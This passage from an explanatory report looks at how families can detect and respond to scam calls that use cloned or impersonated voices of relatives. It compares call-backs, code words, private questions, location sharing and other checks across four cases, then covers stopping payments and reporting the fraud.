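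The most common problem with calling the relative is that they don't answer. Suppose a daughter answers 60% of calls when she is safe and none if she has been kidnapped. An unanswered call is then 2.5 times as likely if she has been kidnapped (1 ÷ 0.4). If her mother first gave the story a 1% chance of being true, the unanswered call should raise her estimate to about 2.5%. That is still low, but few frightened parents will react so calmly. Criminals also explain the silence in advance by saying the police have taken the phone.

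It helps to have several numbers to call. If a housemate, a partner and a colleague each have a 50% chance of answering within a few minutes, and those chances are independent, the family will reach at least one of them 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). Whoever answers must also know where the relative is. A workplace number is especially useful, since Schildhorn's daughter-in-law found Brett by calling his office. A paper list is worth having because people who keep every number in their phone may struggle to look one up while speaking on it.

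If a caller threatens to kill a child and forbids the parent to hang up, the parent has to defy the caller to make a call-back. Benda lists a demand to stay on the line as a sign of a scam, and the advice to hang up anyway is probably right for nearly all such calls. But a parent who believes the threat won't hang up, and needs a check they can make while staying on the line.

### A second person who calls while the first stays on the line

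If someone else makes the call to check, the target can keep talking to the scammer, who has nothing to object to. This worked for Jennifer DeStefano, but it requires a second person within reach who knows what to do.

Deborah Del Mastro mouthed a warning to her husband as she left the house, but it didn't tell him to call Sarah. A written note would have been better, because the caller could hear the room but not see it. She could have written "Call Sarah now, don't speak" in a few seconds.

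A person who is alone can send a text. Mobile phones can generally send messages during a call, and Del Mastro texted the caller pictures of her receipts while he kept her on the line. She could have texted Sarah too, but she was afraid, and the caller demanded an explanation whenever she went quiet. Families could prepare by agreeing that a one-word text, such as "ringing?", means "call everyone and find out who is missing".

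The second person may also be a stranger, such as a bank clerk. Benda writes that banks train their staff to notice unusual withdrawals, extreme urgency, cash couriers and customers being coached over the phone. He concedes that some customers come prepared to lie about what the payment is for. Sharon Brightwell's caller gave her a reason to mislead her bank, so a clerk who asked what the $15,000 was for might have learned nothing. It might have worked better to ask whether anyone had told her to keep the withdrawal quiet, because she could have truthfully said yes without revealing the story.

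Eva Velasquez, head of the Identity Theft Resource Center, says in Roy's *Signs a relative may be caught in a scam* that a remark such as "I can't tell you about it" from a normally chatty relative is a reason for the family to ask more. Asking is more likely to help with frauds that last for weeks, but it could still help in a bail scam, where the criminals often return for a second payment.

### A code word

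The target asks for a code word that the family agreed on earlier, which a criminal who has only copied the voice can't supply. This check works equally well against a cloned voice and an actor. It also works against live voice conversion, because the software only changes how the criminal sounds.

There is less evidence for a family code word than the number of recommendations suggests. The FBI, Benda and Ferraro all advise families to agree on a word or phrase, but none of them cites a survey of how many families have one or a trial of whether people remember it. The simulated scam calls to seven pairs of relatives and friends tested a cloned voice and a trusted number, but not a code word. Researchers could fairly easily run a trial by asking families to choose a word, calling them unexpectedly six months later, and counting how many asked for it and how many could give it.

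Until someone does that, we can only estimate the value of a code word from assumptions. Suppose a real grandson in trouble remembers the word 70% of the time and a criminal never guesses it. Then a caller who gives the right word is genuine. A wrong answer is weaker evidence, because 30% of genuine callers would also give one. If the caller had a 50% chance of being genuine beforehand, a wrong answer would lower it to about 23% (0.3 ÷ 1.3). So a family should call back a caller who has forgotten the word rather than abandon him.

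People may also fail to ask. In *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026), Kimberly Hyun, a marketing professor who studies voices and persuasion, recommends a code word. Her research found that people drop their defences when a voice has a similar timbre to that of someone they know. Del Mastro, DeStefano, Brightwell and Schildhorn were all certain whom they had heard, so they would have had no reason to test the caller. Ferraro's version deals with this better than most because anyone who claims to be in distress or to need money is asked the question, however familiar they sound. If the whole family knows this rule, a grandmother need not feel that asking accuses her grandson of lying.

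The check is also harder because the relative's voice is on the line so briefly. The target can still ask whoever is speaking for the code word, and a captor can be asked to get it from the captive. A real kidnapper could do that in seconds, while a fake one has to make an excuse. But he may shout, and a parent who fears for a child may not dare to insist.

Benda says the word should not be posted online or easy to guess, which rules out the names of pets and streets. Writing it on a card beside a grandparent's telephone seems a reasonable compromise. A burglar could read it, but scam callers are usually far away, and forgetting the word is the greater risk. The person who answers must also avoid revealing the word, since a caller who is asked "Is it pineapple?" only has to say yes.

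### A question only the relative could answer

A private question needs no preparation, which is its main advantage over a code word. Benda still suggests agreeing on the question in advance and choosing one whose answer is not on social media or in public records.

That rules out more than people may expect. Benda lists obituaries, data brokers, breached accounts and earlier scam reports among criminals' sources of personal details. An obituary names grandchildren and home towns. A better question is about something trivial that nobody would have written down, such as what the grandson broke on his last visit.

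The question must also have one definite answer. During her kidnapping call, Kathie Gross asked only where her daughter was, and a vague reply convinced her. A question with a false premise avoids this problem. If a grandmother who has no dog asks whether the dog is all right, a real grandson will be confused and an impostor will probably say yes. But a grandson with a head injury might also say yes, and a sobbing caller may not answer.

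CyberSec24 advises asking the caller questions but basing the decision on independent contact with the family. A good answer should not be enough reason to send money if a call-back is still possible.

### Location sharing

Relatives can share their phones' locations with each other. A parent can then check the map during a call without speaking and without the relative having to answer, which avoids both of the main problems with a call-back. If the map shows the daughter's phone at her office as usual, the story of a cartel's car is much less likely to be true.

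The map shows where the phone is, which may not be where its owner is. Real kidnappers might leave the phone behind, and a fake lawyer can say that the police are holding it. The map may still help in the lawyer's case, because a phone in police custody should not be at the daughter's desk. If the position is old, or the phone is switched off or has a flat battery, the parent learns almost nothing and, if already frightened, may take this as confirmation of the caller's story.

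The family must also have set up location sharing beforehand. That is common enough for a 15-year-old like Brianna DeStefano, but a 37-year-old may not want her mother to know where she is all day. Constant sharing can also help an abusive partner, or anyone else who gets into the account, track someone. Adults who dislike it could share their location only while travelling, when they are harder to reach and a story about an accident is more plausible.

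### Listening for flaws

In December 2024 and December 2025 the FBI advised people to listen closely to tone and word choice. It undermined this advice in the same sentence of the later notice by conceding that real and cloned voices "can sound nearly identical". Ferraro gives the same tip and adds that anyone in doubt should hang up.

But the targets of these calls often have no doubt about the voice. The listening experiments also showed that a real voice can sound odd. Emily Wu, an attorney at the FTC, describes callers who speak softly or make an excuse for sounding different. If the caller is an actor, the voice will contain no trace of software.

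Word choice is the more useful half of the FBI's tip, because a mistake like saying "Gramma" instead of "Gramma Beth" exposes both a cloned voice and a human impersonator. A wrong word is a reason to hang up, but it isn't safe to pay just because the voice sounds right. The security experts AARP interviewed agreed that people don't need to outsmart the technology and should pause and verify.

### Posting less

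The FBI recommends that people keep their accounts private, limit their followers to people they know, and post fewer public images and recordings of themselves. This could prevent voice cloning if the criminals would otherwise have copied the voice from the family's own posts. It does little about recordings that other people publish, such as the school and sports interviews with Brianna DeStefano that The Daily Wire mentions.

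Hiding family connections may do more good than hiding voices. According to CyberSec24, the FTC warns that scammers look on social media for details such as where family members live. A scammer can use these without a recording of the relative's voice, and they are easier to remove than years of videos. But a gang that makes cold calls doesn't need these details.

### The checks applied to the four telephone cases

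| Check | Del Mastro, 2026 | DeStefano, 2023 | Brightwell, 2025 | Schildhorn, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call-back | Perhaps: Sarah answered that afternoon, but the caller forbade hanging up | Perhaps: Brianna was resting, but her father was nearby | Perhaps not until lunch: Monroe was at work | Probably: Brett was at his office |
| Second person calls | Probably, if her husband had known to call Sarah | Worked | Worked, but after she had paid | Worked, although he wasn't trying to check |
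| Code word or private question | Doubtful: the caller dictated what she could say | Perhaps: the voice replied to her | Perhaps, before the "lawyer" took over | Perhaps: the voice replied to him |
| Location sharing | Probably, if Sarah had agreed to it | Probably, if Brianna had her phone | Probably, if Monroe had agreed to it | Probably, but he was driving |
| Listening for flaws | No | No | No | No |
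| Posting less | Unknown | Doubtful | Unknown | Very doubtful |

The entries for a code word are the least certain, because they depend on whether a parent who had just recognised a child's voice would have thought to ask for it. The "no" for listening is much more certain, because each of the four parents listened and was convinced. Posting less scores poorly partly because nobody has established that any of the four voices came from a public recording.

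The checks would also be less separate in practice than they look in the table. In Del Mastro's case, location sharing would have given her a reason to risk a call, and a call would have settled the matter. If a single check has perhaps a 50% chance of success, a family that can use two or three is much better off.

### If the threat might be real

Some emergencies are real, so a check should do no harm if the story is true. This is easy to achieve for an alleged arrest. A parent can look up the number of the jail, the court or the public defender's office and call to ask whether it has the relative's name. If the relative has been arrested, they spend a little longer in custody while the parent checks. Benda points out that a genuine police department should not object to independent verification.

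Treating a real kidnapping as a scam could get the captive killed, and many parents will think even a small chance of that justifies paying. But besides checking the story or paying, a parent can keep the caller talking while someone else calls the police, as one of the mothers in the dance studio did. The caller may have threatened to kill the captive if anyone contacts the police, but he can't hear a call made from another room. In parts of the United States, a person who is alone can text 911. The leaflet *'Grandparent' Scams Are Pervasive & More Sophisticated*, from the town of Medfield, Massachusetts, advises residents to report such calls to local police immediately, without first working out whether they are scams.

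Unlike a family, the police can send an officer to the daughter's workplace and, in an emergency, ask her phone company where her phone is. This matters most when the relative really is unreachable, as with the student in Singapore whom officers traced within six hours.

While the police look for the relative, the parent can stall the caller. The parent can reasonably ask to hear the captive again, ask for the code word and say that raising the money will take a while, but would be wise not to volunteer the relative's name, surname or workplace. DeStefano kept her caller negotiating for less than four minutes, which was long enough for someone to find Brianna.

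The FBI advises families to try to reach the relative before considering payment, and to ask whether the kidnapper's claims make sense. It is hard to believe that a cartel would release a hostage for the $1,200 left in a couple's accounts, though this is much easier to see afterwards. If nobody can reach the relative and the demand continues, the family should get advice from the police or the FBI before sending any money.

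### Stopping a payment

How much a victim can recover depends mostly on how they paid and how soon they recognise the scam. Money's *How the Grandparent Scam Works* notes that criminals ask for payment by gift card, cryptocurrency, wire transfer or payment app because these payments are harder to refund.

| How the money went | What to do first | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer for cash pickup | Ask the transfer company to cancel it | Good until someone collects the cash, then very poor |
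| Bank transfer or payment app | Call the bank's or app's fraud department | Better if the money is still in the receiving account |
| Gift card | Give the card company the card number and receipt | Depends on whether any balance is left |
| Cryptocurrency | Report the receiving address to the exchange and the FBI | Usually poor |
| Cash in a parcel | Ask the carrier to intercept it | Possible only before delivery |
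| Cash handed to a courier | Call the police with a description of the car | Poor |

US federal rules let someone who has sent a personal transfer abroad cancel it within 30 minutes of paying if nobody has collected it. Del Mastro learned the truth hours after her first payments, and the criminals could collect even the last one within minutes, so the right to cancel would hardly have helped her.

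For bank transfers, Benda says rapid reporting "may improve the chance" of stopping or recovering funds, but he gives no deadline or success rate. Recovery depends on the victim's bank reaching the receiving bank before the criminals empty the account. His association is trying to speed this up with a directory of fraud contacts and standard documents for requesting a hold or a return. He also wants Congress to protect banks from liability when they delay suspicious payments in good faith, which suggests that some banks hesitate to do so now. Benda represents the banks, and most of his other proposals would put new duties on telephone companies and social media platforms. American banks generally have no legal duty to refund a payment that a customer was tricked into making, and he doesn't propose one.

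Banks can also flag an unusual payment and may call the customer before the money leaves. In a poll of 4,456 American adults that the association commissioned in February 2026, three in five had received a fraud alert, and 96% of those found the alerts valuable. The poll measured opinion, not money saved, and is weak evidence about distress scams, in which an alert would reach someone who wants the payment to go through. Del Mastro sent her money in small amounts from shop counters, where a $500 transfer to Mexico is not unusual.

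Wu writes that the cash is gone once a courier has it. Reporting the scam quickly can still help because the criminals often come back for more, which is how police in Jinan caught two of them.

### Reporting, and what to keep

The National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit, tells victims of grandparent scams to report to local police, IC3 and their bank. Victims should contact the bank first if the money might still be in transit. The FTC takes reports at ReportFraud.ftc.gov, including those about scam calls that failed. People aged 60 or over who need help with the IC3 form can call the Justice Department's Elder Justice Hotline (1-833-FRAUD-11), and the Senate Aging Committee also runs a fraud hotline (1-855-303-9470).

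The FBI's notices of December 2024 and December 2025 together ask for most of what a victim could have:

- phone numbers, names and addresses that the criminals used
- the date, type and amount of each payment, with account numbers, the receiving bank or the cryptocurrency address
- texts, voice messages and any picture or video sent as proof of life
- how the contact began, what the criminals wanted the money for and what the victim told them

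A transfer receipt is worth keeping because it names the person who was to collect the money. If a courier comes instead, the number plate and the time of the visit may be enough for police to find the ride in a company's records. A screenshot of the call log is worth taking at once. Del Mastro's caller changed numbers during the day, and a victim relying on memory might report only one.

A voicemail or a recording of the call is the most valuable evidence, and victims most often lack it. It could help the police connect several victims with one gang, and only a recording could let an analyst judge whether the voice was cloned. Victims without one should write down the exact words the voice spoke, in order, on the day of the call, before talking to reporters or reading about other cases. It is especially useful to record whether the caller used the relative's name before the victim did.

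Reporting a scam should not cost anything. In July 2026 the FBI warned that criminals posing as its IC3 staff were using AI-generated videos and copies of the IC3 website to target people who had already lost money. According to Benda, the supposed investigators usually then claim that they have located the stolen funds and that the victim only has to pay a fee to get them back.
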